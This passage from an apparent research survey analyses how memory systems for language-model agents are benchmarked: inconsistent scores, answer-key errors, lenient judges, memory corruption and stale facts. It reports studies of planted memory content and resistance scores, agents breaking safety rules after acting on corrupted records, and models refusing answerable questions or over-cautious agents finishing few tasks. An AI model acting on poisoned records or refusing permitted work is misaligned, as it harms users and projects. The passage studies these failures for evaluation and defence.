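Many remarks in LoCoMo make sense only with their dates. A system can't tell from "We went camping last weekend" when the trip took place unless it also knows when the speaker said it. About a fifth of the 1,540 questions are temporal, so a fault in handling dates could lower the overall score by up to 20 points. In Mem0's comparison, ChatGPT's memory scored only 21.7% on temporal questions, which Chhikara and colleagues attribute to missing timestamps in the notes it produced. LangMem scored 23.4% on temporal questions in that comparison, but 86.9% in a later table from Memori Labs, which also sells a memory system.

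A system's score can also depend on how long the tester waits between loading a conversation and asking questions about it. Chhikara and colleagues found that Zep often failed to answer correctly just after they had loaded a conversation, but did much better when they repeated the same searches several hours later. They suspect that Zep was still building its graph in the background. A tester who didn't know this could record a low score because the system had not finished storing the conversation.

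The full-context baseline uses no memory system, yet it scored 72.9% in Mem0's comparison and 87.5% in Memori Labs' table. The difference must come from other parts of the setup, such as the answering model, its instructions or the judge.

| Source of the scores | Full context | Zep | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues | 72.9% | 66.0% | 66.9% |
| Memori Labs | 87.5% | 79.1% | 62.5% |

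Zep scores 13 points higher in the second table, but it is about as far below full context as before (7 points in the first table and 8 in the second). Mem0 goes from 6 points below full context to 25 points below, so something specific to Mem0 must have differed, either its version or how the tester ran it. Memori Labs' own system scored highest of the memory systems in its table.

Category scores could help locate such differences, but Mem0's paper appears to mislabel three of them. Weighted by the number of questions in each LoCoMo category, Mem0's scores average 62.1%, not the published 66.9%. They average 66.9% if the scores labeled open-domain are for single-hop questions, those labeled single-hop are for multi-hop questions, and those labeled multi-hop are for open-domain questions. The same relabeling reproduces the published totals for Zep and LangMem. If this relabeling is right,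 Zep's reported lead on open-domain questions was a lead on single-hop questions, which make up more than half the test.

### The 446 questions that most papers omit

LoCoMo's adversarial questions ask about things that the conversation does not support, so a system should say that it can't answer. Chhikara and colleagues left these questions out because the dataset provides no answers for them, and Zep gave the same reason. But a judge could still score them by checking whether the system declined to answer.

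Without the adversarial questions, a system loses no points for inventing an answer when it has nothing relevant in memory. Suppose two systems both score 80% on the other 1,540 questions, but one handles 90% of the adversarial questions correctly and the other only 10%. On all 1,986 questions, they would score 82% and 64%.

Memory systems do seem to differ this much in how often they decline to answer. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on conversations that include images. On questions whose evidence the researchers had removed, Mem0 and MemOS, which both use an unmodified language model, correctly declined 77% and 68% of the time. The other five, whose developers had trained the model further for memory tasks, declined 9% to 23% of the time. One of these, M2A, uses a model that scored 82% on such questions without the memory system.

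Ren and colleagues suggest that this training rewards correct answers but not justified refusals. The percentages are consistent with only 22 such questions per system, so they are rough, but a gap of more than 40 points is too large to be noise.

Including the adversarial questions can also raise a score. Hebb Mind scored 73.8% on the usual 1,540 questions, 88.3% on the adversarial ones and 77.0% on both sets combined. A system can therefore gain three points when its evaluation includes questions that competitors left out, or lose many more if it rarely declines to answer.

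### Errors in the answer key

In *We audited LoCoMo*, Penfield Labs found errors in the answer key for 99 of the 1,540 questions (6.4%). It published the full list of errors and its scripts.

Some answers in the key depend on information that no system receives. The answer to one question is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker says only "this beauty" and the image caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in a search phrase that the dataset's creators used to find the picture. Other answers have the wrong date. When someone speaking on a Thursday mentions "last Saturday", the key gives the date of the Sunday. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong person.

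If the answer key is wrong on all 99 questions, a perfect system marked strictly against it would score 93.6%. Zep's current score of 94.7% means about 1,458 answers were marked correct, but only 1,441 questions would have correct keys. The judge must then have accepted at least 17 answers to questions with faulty keys, either because Zep's answers matched the errors or because the judge was lenient. Mem0's 92.5% is about a point below the 93.6% ceiling. At this level, a higher score may reflect the key and the judge more than memory.

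Errors in the answer key lower most systems' scores by a similar amount, so they may not change the ranking unless one system tends to make the same mistakes as the key. For example, a system that mixes up speakers could gain on the 24 misattributed questions, which are worth 1.6 points in total. Building conversations from a scripted answer key, as Spencer did, avoids many of these errors.

### Lenient judges

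Penfield Labs also tested the judge. It wrote deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions and had GPT-4o-mini mark them, using the prompts and settings of published evaluations. When an answer gave a wrong name or date, the judge caught the error about 89% of the time. But it accepted 62.8% of vague answers that were on the right topic but gave none of the required details. In the commute example, the judge would probably reject "54 minutes" but might accept "you drive to work and listen to podcasts on the way".

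Accepting wrong answers as correct raises a system's total score by an amount that depends on how many wrong answers the system gives, and of what kind. If a system answers 70% of questions correctly and all its errors are specific, accepting 11% of them raises its score to 73%. If all its errors are vague, accepting 63% raises it to 89%. Penfield Labs concludes that score differences smaller than 63% can't be interpreted, but this doesn't follow, because 63% is the acceptance rate for vague wrong answers, not the error in the total score.

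Two equally accurate systems could get very different scores if one gives vague answers when its search fails. Instructing a system to always offer some answer could raise its score without improving its memory.

Answers can be marked more carefully. Ren and colleagues used a much larger judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, and compared its marks with those of GPT-5.4-mini and with the consensus of three people. The two models agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is reassuring about ordinary answers, but both models could still be too lenient on vague ones, which Penfield Labs tested directly.

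The strictness of the judge usually affects scores more than rankings. Hebb Mind scored 77.9% with a lenient judge and 73.8% with a strict one. In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini mark six systems on LoCoMo using three sets of instructions, each taken from the developers of one of the systems.

| System | F1 | MAGMA's instructions | Nemori's instructions | SimpleMem's instructions |
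|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGMA | 0.467 | 67.0% | 74.1% | 66.5% |
| Nemori | 0.502 | 60.2% | 78.1% | 64.9% |
| MemoryOS | 0.413 | 55.3% | 58.9% | 55.2% |
| A-Mem | 0.116 | 48.0% | 51.2% | 48.2% |
| SimpleMem | 0.268 | 29.4% | 29.8% | 28.9% |
| MemSkill | 0.082 | 22.1% | 22.0% | 12.7% |

In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the top two systems switch places depending on whose instructions are used. MAGMA leads by seven points under its own developers' instructions, and Nemori leads by four under its own developers' instructions. The choice of instructions alone moves Nemori's score by 18 points. The bottom four places never change, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the ranking is stable. Jiang and two of the coauthors also developed MAGMA, though they report the result that favors Nemori.

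More encouragingly, the A-Mem score in the table is close to the 48.4% that Chhikara and colleagues had measured, also using GPT-4o-mini. Separate teams can therefore get nearly the same score when their setups are similar.

### MemDelta: changing one component at a time

None of the comparisons between companies can show how much each difference contributed, because several things changed at once. In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) varied the components separately on the 500 questions of LongMemEval-S.

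The starting point was a plain RAG system that split the history into chunks of about 512 tokens and returned the ten best matches. GPT-4o-mini wrote and graded the answers. The model scored 2.2% with no history and 3.2% with randomly chosen chunks, so guessing contributed very little.

Wang then changed only the embedding model used for the search. Accuracy was 47.2% with MiniLM, a small model that represents each chunk by 384 numbers, and 53.4% with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which uses 1,536. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004).

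One question is how long the user's commute is, and the right answer is 45 minutes each way. The search with MiniLM returned a passage from a different context that mentioned "an hour each way", and the model repeated it. The search with OpenAI's embeddings found the right passage.

The effect of the better embeddings varied by question type. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on temporal questions, questions that combine sessions, and questions about facts the user had stated in a single session. It stayed the same on questions about updated facts. It fell by 5 and 10 points on the two remaining types, but each drop amounts to only three questions.

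The change also removed Mem0's apparent advantage over RAG. Building Mem0's memory for each question took about two hours and more than 1,000 calls to a language model, so Wang compared Mem0 with the other methods on only 88 questions.

| Method | Correct out of 88 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RAG with OpenAI embeddings | 65 | 73.9% |
| Mem0 | 64 | 72.7% |
| RAG with MiniLM | 54 | 61.4% |
| Full context | 53 | 60.2% |

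Mem0 beats one version of RAG and scores one question below the other, which is effectively a tie. Wang describes this as a reversal, but the results are compatible with Mem0 being anywhere from 11 points worse than the better RAG system to 8 points better. The embeddings were also similar but not identical, because Mem0 used a different OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002.

The experiment shows that a 10-question lead over a weak baseline is poor evidence for a memory design. Mem0's design may still be useful, because none of the 88 questions are about time or updated facts, where Wang thinks extracting facts might help most. But Mem0 cost about 50 times as much to prepare as RAG, with no measurable gain in accuracy on these questions.

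### What happened to the failed runs

Twelve of Wang's 100 Mem0 runs failed because of empty responses, database timeouts or crashes. Wang excluded these runs instead of counting them as wrong, and notes that this may slightly favor Mem0. Counting them as wrong would have given Mem0 a score of 64%.

Excluding failures can also change the mix of questions. Of the first 100 questions in the benchmark's order, 70 are about facts from a single session and 30 combine sessions. Excluding the 12 failures removed two single-session questions and ten that combine sessions, leaving 68 and 20. The questions that combine sessions were much harder. Mem0 answered only 20% of the remaining ones correctly, compared with 88% of the remaining single-session questions.

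Which way of counting is right depends on what the reader wants to know. A company choosing a product should count crashes as failures, because its users would experience them that way. A researcher who wants to know whether extracting facts works better than storing raw text might reasonably set aside a database timeout. Readers can calculate the score either way only if the paper reports how many runs failed and on which questions.

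Another of Wang's comparisons also scores two systems on different sets of questions. An agent that kept its own notes, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, scored 42% on the first 100 questions. The paper compares this with the 47.2% that RAG with MiniLM scored on all 500. But RAG correctly answered 53 of the 70 single-session questions in the first 100, so it scored at least 53% on those 100. The agent therefore scored at least 11 points lower than RAG on the same questions, about twice the gap that the paper reports.

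### Changing the answering model

Wang also compared RAG with full context using three answering models. The embedding model was MiniLM throughout.

| Answering model | Questions | RAG | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 300 | 44.7% | 14.0% |

Whether retrieval works better than giving the model the whole history depends on which model is tested. The whole history worked better with Gemini, retrieval worked better with Claude Sonnet, and there was no clear difference with GPT-4o-mini.

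The three rows use different numbers of questions, so their absolute scores aren't comparable, but within each row, both methods answered the same questions. The mix of questions is also unlikely to explain Gemini's result. On the 88 questions from the Mem0 test, all of which are among the first 100, GPT-4o-mini did about equally well with RAG and full context.

Claude Sonnet's low score came mostly from refusals. On 188 of the 300 questions, it replied that it didn't have the information, even though the answer was in the history. When Wang shortened the history to about 47,000 tokens, refusals fell from 63% to 41% and accuracy rose to 38%. Part of that rise came from easier questions, because the shortened version used only the first 100, on which Sonnet scored 61% with RAG. But Sonnet had refused those types of question especially often, so the shorter history probably helped too.

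These models are much less capable than current ones, and newer models may refuse much less often, so the exact differences are of limited use today. The experiment still shows that a conclusion about retrieval can depend on which model reads the retrieved text. He and colleagues found smaller differences of this kind with more recent models.

### When the same model also writes the memory

In Wang's RAG tests, the answering model did not affect what the system stored. But many memory systems also use a language model to write and organize their records, usually in a fixed format that other software can read, such as JSON. In these systems, a weaker model can lower the score both by storing information badly and by answering badly.

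Jiang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller open-weight model, on two memory systems. They counted how often each model's output broke the required format while the model was maintaining the memory.

| System | Model | Answer score | Format errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemori | GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 17.9% |
| Nemori | Qwen2.5-3B | 44.7% | 30.4% |
| SimpleMem | GPT-4o-mini | 28.9% | 1.2% |
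| SimpleMem | Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 4.8% |

Jiang and colleagues describe a "silent failure", in which a model converses fluently while failed writes degrade its memory. They also argue that more complex memory systems suffer more from a weak model, but the evidence for this is mixed. Nemori made more format errors and lost more points than SimpleMem, but SimpleMem lost a larger share of its score (65% against 43%).

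The experiment also can't show how much of the loss came from bad records. It counts only format errors that the software could recover from, so many may have done no harm. And a three-billion-parameter model would give worse answers than GPT-4o-mini even with identical records. Building the memory once with the stronger model and having both models answer from it would separate the effect of bad records from the effect of weaker answering.

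## What happens when stored memories are wrong?

When a memory system stores false or incomplete records, its later answers depend on them. LoCoMo and LongMemEval reveal such faults only indirectly. The store is empty when the test begins, and everything in the history is true when it is said. Any false record therefore comes from the tested system, and it appears in the results as another wrong answer.

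A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step caused it. The system may have extracted a false fact or failed to update an old one, or the answering model may have ignored a correct record. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) separate these cases by comparing the store with an annotated list of about 15,000 facts after each session. They found that existing systems accumulate errors while extracting and updating facts, and that these errors carry over into answers. But this method covers only the errors that a system happens to make, so an experimenter who wants to measure the effect of a particular error has to introduce it.

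### Five kinds of fault

Studies that introduce errors use faults of five main kinds, which the commute example can illustrate:

- random noise: a passage from a novel appears in the middle of the user's chat
- a plausible wrong detail: the record gives the commute as 54 minutes instead of 45
- a drifted summary: after several rewrites, "might take a job 45 minutes away" has become "commutes 45 minutes"
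- a record from another user: a colleague's 20-minute commute, correct for the colleague, ends up among this user's records
- planted content: someone else deliberately gets a false commute into the store

A planted claim can look exactly like an accidental error, but whoever plants it can choose the detail that does the most harm, so tests with randomly chosen errors may understate the danger. Records from other users can do harm without any bad intent, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *No Attacker Needed*, a study of agents that share stored information between users. Stale memories are a separate problem because they were once true, but several of the studies below include them among the memory faults they study.

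The experimenter also has to decide where to introduce the error. Putting it in the history tests whether the system keeps errors out of its store, while putting it directly in the store tests how the system behaves once an error is there.

### One record correct, corrupted or removed

The most direct test of the damage a wrong record does is to run the same task with the record correct, corrupted and removed, changing nothing else. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with coding agents, which keep notes about a project between tasks. In one example, a branch of the code is recorded as unprotected, although the project's rules now protect it. The agent relies on the record and tries to overwrite the branch, when it should have submitted its change for review.

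The main test has 150 cases, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent's model. In 125 cases the agent should carry out an operation, and in the other 25 it should stop. Predefined checks on the outcome give three measures:

- overall correctness: the share of all cases that end in the required outcome without breaking a safety rule
- act completion: the same share, but only for the 125 cases that require an operation
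- unsafe action rate: the share of all cases in which the agent breaks at least one safety rule

| Record | Overall correctness | Act completion | Unsafe action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0.0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, then repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0.0% |

Corrupting one record lowered overall correctness by 42.0 points, while removing it lowered correctness by 35.4 points. Most of the loss therefore came from lacking the true information, and only 6.6 points came from having false information in its place.

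The difference in the unsafe action rate is much larger. When the record was removed, the agent failed in 82 cases and broke a safety rule in 14 of them. When the record was corrupted, it failed in 92 cases and broke a safety rule in 64. False information often leads an agent to do the wrong thing, rather than just fail to finish the task as it usually does when information is missing.

The table's last row shows the researchers' own repair procedure, also called StateWise. Before the agent acts, the procedure removes or changes one record at a time to find out which ones affect the planned action. It checks those records against the current state of the project or asks a simulated developer, corrects the store, and has the agent plan again. The results are better than when the record is correct from the start, probably in part because the developer's answers give the agent extra information.

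Peng and colleagues chose records that the tasks depended on, so the 42-point loss is not an estimate of everyday damage. They also examined 100 real coding sessions and found 40 likely cases in which an agent kept relying on old information despite evidence against it. That count is rough because a language model did the initial labeling.

### Errors in the history: ten nights of rewriting

Zou (2026) put the errors into the history instead in *Can an LLM dream?* An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each 130,000 tokens long and built mostly from LongMemEval sessions. Every night it rewrote its memory from the day's transcript, within a size limit.

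Before each rewrite, Zou corrupted 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the turns in one of two ways. Detail corruption either changed one or two details in a turn to plausible wrong ones or replaced the turn with an earlier one by the same speaker. Random-text corruption either scattered words from *Moby-Dick* through a turn or replaced the whole turn with a passage from the novel.

The agent answered each question in the evening, with the day's transcript available, and again the next morning from memory alone. Overnight loss is evening accuracy minus morning accuracy. Final recall is accuracy after the tenth night.

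| Turns corrupted | Overnight loss, details | Overnight loss, random text | Final recall, details | Final recall, random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 8 points | 76% | 76% |
| 5% | 8 points | 10 points | 76% | 78% |
| 10% | 13 points | 10 points | 71% | 77% |
| 20% | 16 points | 14 points | 69% | 70% |
| 40% | 21 points | 14 points | 60% | 76% |

At the highest dose, wrong details raised the overnight loss from 8 to 21 points, while random text raised it to 14. The gap was wider after the tenth night, when wrong details had lowered final recall by about 16 points and random text had not measurably lowered it. It is unclear why the overnight loss from random text did not show up in final recall. At a 5 percent dose, wrong details did no measurable harm on either measure. The study used only three conversation histories, so differences of a few points could be chance.

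### Why plausible errors do more harm than noise

Random text did less damage than detail corruption, even though it changed a similar share of the turns that contained an answer (40% versus 37% at the 40% dose). The damage differed because the model handled the corrupted turns differently. After nine nights of one random-text run, the memory held 112 notes marking material as corrupted and no text from *Moby-Dick*, although the instructions never mentioned corruption. The memory from one detail-corruption run held one such note.

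Many answers appear in more than one turn, so an intact copy often survived. When at least one copy was intact and at least one was corrupted, the agent answered 79% of questions correctly if the corruption was random text, but only 40% if it was wrong details. Without corruption, it answered 75% correctly. Random text at worst removes a copy of the answer, and the agent can use another. A wrong detail contradicts the intact copies. If one turn gives the commute as 45 minutes and another gives 54, nothing in either turn shows which is right.

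A model can sometimes reject a false record that conflicts with what it learned in training. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested 20 models and found that they corrected false facts of this kind, while false preferences and personas persisted. A model doesn't learn the length of a particular user's commute in training, so it has the least protection against errors in the personal facts that memory systems exist to store.

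Models also usually rely on a false record once it is retrieved. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), invalid memories led to misinformation in 100% of cases with a Gemma model and 96.2% with a Qwen model.

### Errors that rewriting creates

Zou added errors from outside, but a system can also produce them by rewriting its own records. *Memory Is a Derivation* followed memories through repeated rounds of extraction and merging. After the first extraction, a Qwen model had changed the timing of an event in 7.0% of memories and its status as planned, uncertain or real in 12.0%. By the fourth round, these shares had risen to 91.1% and 92.6%, compared with 69.7% and 78.1% for the Gemma model. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so the increase may not come from rewriting alone.

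*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared ways of updating an agent's notes on past tasks. The agent scored 76.6 with the raw records of those tasks and 43.2 when a model kept rewriting the notes in place. When the model only added new notes, the agent scored 50.0 if the model could see the old notes while writing and 70.0 if it couldn't. This suggests that mistakes in old notes influence new ones even when the model doesn't edit the old notes.

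When no corruption was added, Zou found no such decline in recall of facts stored up to ten nights earlier. Zou's model, Claude Opus 5.5, may write more carefully than the models in the other studies. The agent also edited individual items each night, which gives errors fewer chances to spread than repeatedly condensing everything. Drift is evidently not inevitable, but the studies differ too much to tell which explanation is right.

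### Two small tests with other kinds of noise

In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how bad memories affect an agent's performance on four computer tasks, such as sorting email and tracking conference deadlines. They moved key requirements from the instructions into the agent's memory, then added other entries by hand. Qwen3.5-Plus's average score fell from 67.3 with clean memory to 44.0 with irrelevant entries, 37.3 with conflicting versions of the key facts, and 33.8 with plausible but incorrect rules or values.

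Plausible errors again did the most harm, but noise lowered scores by 23 points here and by almost nothing in Zou's final test. Noise was different in the two studies. A passage of *Moby-Dick* is obviously out of place in a chat about travel plans, while an irrelevant entry in an agent's memory looks like any other entry.

One task also accounts for much of the average loss. The score on the conference tracker task fell from 77 to 23 in all three conditions. Without that task, the average losses would be 13 points for irrelevant entries, 22 for conflicts and 27 for misleading entries. The order of the three conditions stays the same, but four tasks with one model are too few for a reliable estimate, and Liang and colleagues present the results only as a diagnostic.

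*Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of bad entries in memory. It took the correct evidence for 34 questions from each of two question sets and added up to three irrelevant, outdated or contradictory entries. It then compared giving this memory directly to the answering model with having a small trained model rewrite it first. Rewriting raised F1 by 4 to 21 points on average, depending on the question set and answering model.

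Those averages include runs with no bad entries, so part of the gain may not come from resisting noise. A better measure would be to compare how much F1 fell between zero and three bad entries with and without the rewriting step.

### Whether an agent notices the error

An agent can notice a false record only if it has something to check the record against. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a web research agent that keeps notes on its plan and the facts it has verified. When its conversation gets too long, the agent can reset it and continue with only the original question and the notes. The researchers altered notes by hand at different points in tasks the agent had otherwise completed successfully.

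When the plan was changed just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the false plan to the end. When a fact was changed several steps after the agent had verified it, the agent often noticed, because the original search results were still in the conversation. The agent never recovered when the changed fact was one it had written before a reset, because the reset had deleted the evidence.

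Zhu and colleagues give no counts, so a detection rate can't be calculated from their test. Their explanation is still convincing, and it applies to any memory system that discards the original text. Discarding the text saves space, but the stored facts can then no longer be checked against it. The researchers suggest storing a pointer to the source with each fact so that the agent can look up the original text.

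Being able to check stored records isn't enough if the agent doesn't do it well. In a second set of 150 cases with corrupted records, Peng and colleagues told an agent to inspect the project and refresh its information. It did so in only 105 cases, and its overall correctness was 42.0%, compared with 88.7% for StateWise.

### Whether a repair lasts

Correcting an agent's current answer leaves the false record in memory, where the agent may use it again. Deleting the record does not remove any conclusions the agent has already drawn from it.

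Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested repair methods on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases with faulty memories. The faults were planted falsehoods (42 cases), stale records (34), records from other users (34) and drifted summaries (40). The researchers identified the faulty memories for each method, so the test measures repair but not detection. They kept only cases in which the fault had changed the final answer.

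Their own method, rollback repair, uses a log of which records led to which claims, actions and later memories. It deletes the faulty records, keeps conclusions that have independent support, and reruns only the affected steps that the final answer needs. The researchers report recovery, the share of cases in which the repaired answer is correct, and recurrence, the share of recovered cases that fail again when the agent gets the same request with the repaired store. Multiplying recovery by (1 − recurrence) gives the share of all cases with a lasting repair.

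| Repair method | Recovery | Recurrence | Lasting repair | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the retrieved memories | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Clear the whole store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Have a language model choose what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Rollback repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Rollback repair, repeating all repeatable steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

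Rollback repair recovers the most cases at first, but the language-model method produces more repairs that last. Repairs hold up best when all the steps are repeated, which takes four times as many model calls as repeating only selected steps. Repeat failures are concentrated in stale records, where 78.1% of the recovered cases failed again. These results all come from single runs with GPT-4o, so the five-point difference in lasting repair between rollback repair and the language-model method could easily be noise.

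Peng and colleagues tested how long a repair lasts by following 32 sequences of four tasks. They cleared the conversation and workspace between tasks and kept only the memory. After StateWise corrected the record in the first task, agents completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely, compared with 1.0% without repair.

Some memory systems may not reliably support even simple deletion. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a test in which each of five memory systems failed at least once to enforce the withdrawal of a record.

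### What a resistance score means

For planted content, the usual measure is resistance, the share of planted claims that a system does not repeat or act on. This score is easy to misread because a system can also resist a claim by failing to find it. If the memory returns the planted record in a share r of cases, and the model follows it in a share f of those, then:

resistance = 1 − r·f

A system can look safer just because its search finds fewer planted records, and a system with no memory has perfect resistance. In an invented example, one system has a poor search (r = 0.4), and its model follows almost every planted record it receives (f = 0.9), so its resistance is 64%. Another has a good search (r = 0.9), and its model rejects half of the planted records it receives (f = 0.5), so its resistance is only 55%. If the first system searches for true records equally badly, it also misses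 60% of those.

A resistance score therefore needs a matching score for recall of true information that arrives the same way as the planted claims. In Spencer's email test, the matching score would measure recall of true facts that appear only in received email.

Caution can greatly reduce the number of tasks agents complete. When Peng and colleagues required approval for each action, agents with a corrupted record took no unsafe actions, but they completed only 23.2% of the tasks that called for an action. Safety Sentry, which uses an action's risk to determine whether to proceed, ask or refuse, reduced unsafe actions to 4.7% in the second set of cases, but agents using it completed only 3.9% of the tasks. An agent that always stopped would have scored 30% for overall correctness on that set, with no unsafe actions, because stopping was the right response in 45 of the 150 cases.

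A perfect score is weaker evidence when there are few trials. StateWise recorded no unsafe actions in 150 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. That limit applies only to errors like those in the test, which may not resemble content that someone plants and tailors to the system.

### Are tests of wrong memories still missing?

Tests of robustness to memory corruption now exist, although Omidi and colleagues in 2025 described robustness tests as absent. These tests differ in the kinds of faults they introduce, how much they introduce, and what they measure.

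| Study | Faults | Dose | Where the fault enters | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Wrong, stale or misapplied record | One record that the task depends on | Store | Overall correctness falls by 42.0 points |
| Zou | Plausible wrong details or random text | 5% to 40% of turns | History | At 40%, overnight loss rises by 13 points for details and 6 for random text |
| Liang and colleagues | Irrelevant, conflicting or misleading entries | Entries added by hand to four tasks | Store | Task score falls by 23 to 34 points |
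| Yang and colleagues | Irrelevant, outdated or contradictory entries | Up to three entries | Store | A trained rewriting step adds 4 to 21 points of F1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Altered plan or fact | Individual notes | Store | Never caught if the note predates a reset |
| Wang and colleagues | Planted, stale, wrong-user or drifted records | One to three records per case | Store | Rollback repair recovers 85.3% of cases |

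The amounts of memory altered in the two studies aren't directly comparable. Zou's 40% left most of the turns containing answers intact, though it sounds far larger than a single record. Peng and colleagues changed only the one record the task depended on. The losses of 42 points in one study and 13 in the other therefore don't show which agent is more robust.

Most of these studies also test a single agent or a repair method, so they can't rank memory systems. Spencer gave four memory designs the same planted claims, but used only 14 questions. MERIT compared several designs using planted outdated records and found a significant loss for one of them.

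Researchers could add faults to the benchmarks developers already use. *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) did this with LongMemEval and Memora by corrupting the information that determines whether a record is valid to use. On LongMemEval, accuracy fell by 40.5 points, and restoring the correct information recovered 39.2 of them. The researchers selected the cases instead of sampling them at random, so the loss may be different across LongMemEval as a whole.

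## What happens when facts, questions or tasks change?

A record that was correct when the system stored it can also become wrong when the facts change. The user with the 45-minute commute might move to an office 20 minutes away. The kind of question can change too, as when a user who used to ask for facts starts asking for advice. The setting or task can also change, as when a company tunes a memory system on chats between friends and then sells it for office work.

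Only changes in the questions, setting or task are distribution shift in the usual sense, because they take the system outside what its developers tuned it on. Handling changes in facts is an ordinary part of a memory system's job. People often change offices, for example, so developers can include such updates in their tuning data, and LongMemEval has a category for them.

### What an update requires

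When the user mentions the new office, the memory system should:

- recognize that the remark conflicts with the 45-minute record, even if the user never calls the old figure out of date
- prefer the new figure when the user asks about the commute
- revise whatever depended on the old figure, such as a daily reminder to leave at 8:10
- keep the old figure for questions about the past, such as how much time the move saves

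FactConsolidation, the part of MemoryAgentBench that tests selective forgetting, mainly measures whether a system chooses a fact's current value over its old one. Hu and colleagues built it from pairs of statements, a true fact and a later, made-up replacement. In one list, a statement credits *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais, and a later one credits it to Thomas Kyd. The statements are numbered, and the instructions explain that higher numbers are newer. Single-hop questions ask for one fact, while multi-hop questions require combining several, such as to find where a person's spouse died. These results are for lists of 262,000 tokens.

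| System | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, full context | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, full context | 60% | 5% |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 54% | 5% |
| BM25 retrieval | 48% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, full context | 45% | 5% |
| MemGPT | 28% | 3% |
| Mem0 | 18% | 2% |
| Zep | 7% | 3% |

The retrieval and memory systems all used GPT-4o-mini, and Mem0, Zep and MemGPT did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone. The questions are answerable, since the reasoning model o4-mini scored 100% on single-hop questions and 80% on multi-hop ones when the list was 6,000 tokens long. At 32,000 tokens, its scores fell to 61% and 14%.

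A model given the current fact can still answer wrongly if it is also given the outdated one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four statements for each of 74 questions from the 6,000-token list. In one version, the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 wrong answers across the two models gave the outdated fact.

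The outdated facts in this benchmark are often true in the real world, which may make models unusually likely to keep using them. Both models answered "Thomas Kyd" when Beaumarchais was not shown, so knowledge from training did not override the list, but it could have influenced the choice when both names were shown. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest using unfamiliar names to separate the effect of training from that of the list. Training does not reinforce a user's old commute, so models may reject it more easily than these results suggest. *CMI-Mem* (2026) also warns against treating the single-hop scores as a measure of memory management alone. With the same memory design, the small Qwen3-4B and the much more capable Qwen3.7-Max both scored 44.2.

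### When old memories are worse than none

Replacing old values works well when the history states the new ones. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) raised accuracy on the 6,000-token single-hop questions from 58.3% to 89.0% by keeping only the latest value of each fact. But often nobody states the new value, and an agent has to infer it from its own failures.

Zhou and colleagues simulated a changing rule with an agent that chooses a tool for each of 160 tasks. A hidden rule determines which tool works, and it is reversed for 40 of the tasks. During the reversal, an agent with append-only memory, which never removes a record, succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. Overwriting records did not help, because the agent replaced a record only after another tool had succeeded, and it kept choosing the old tool. The researchers' own system, TEPA, excludes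 a record from searches once recent outcomes contradict it often enough, but keeps it in an archive. TEPA succeeded on 95.0% of tasks.

The reason for the harm is easy to write down. If a search returns a stale record with probability ξ, and the agent follows it with probability η, memory does more harm than good when

ξ·η > b

where b is the benefit from records that are still correct. If ξ is 0.8 and η is 0.5, the other records have to add more than 40 points of accuracy to make up for the stale one.

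The tool test used a simulated agent that followed its records by fixed rules, with no language model involved. A real model might try another tool after two or three failures. The result shows that memory can be worse than none, but the 10-point gap is not an estimate for real assistants. TEPA's advantage is also specific to the reversal. It led append-only memory by 16.7 points across all 160 tasks, which implies that append-only memory was about 2 points ahead in the other phases.

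In a second simulation, with changing user preferences, append-only memory scored 13.8% during the reversal, compared with 83.7% without memory. Over the whole simulation, the best version of TEPA only matched the score without memory. The latest feedback determined the right answer, so old records were of little use.

TEPA also depends on labels that show which records are about the same thing, and ordinary conversation doesn't include them. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels, TEPA's success rate during the tool reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7%.

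### STALE: changes that nobody announces

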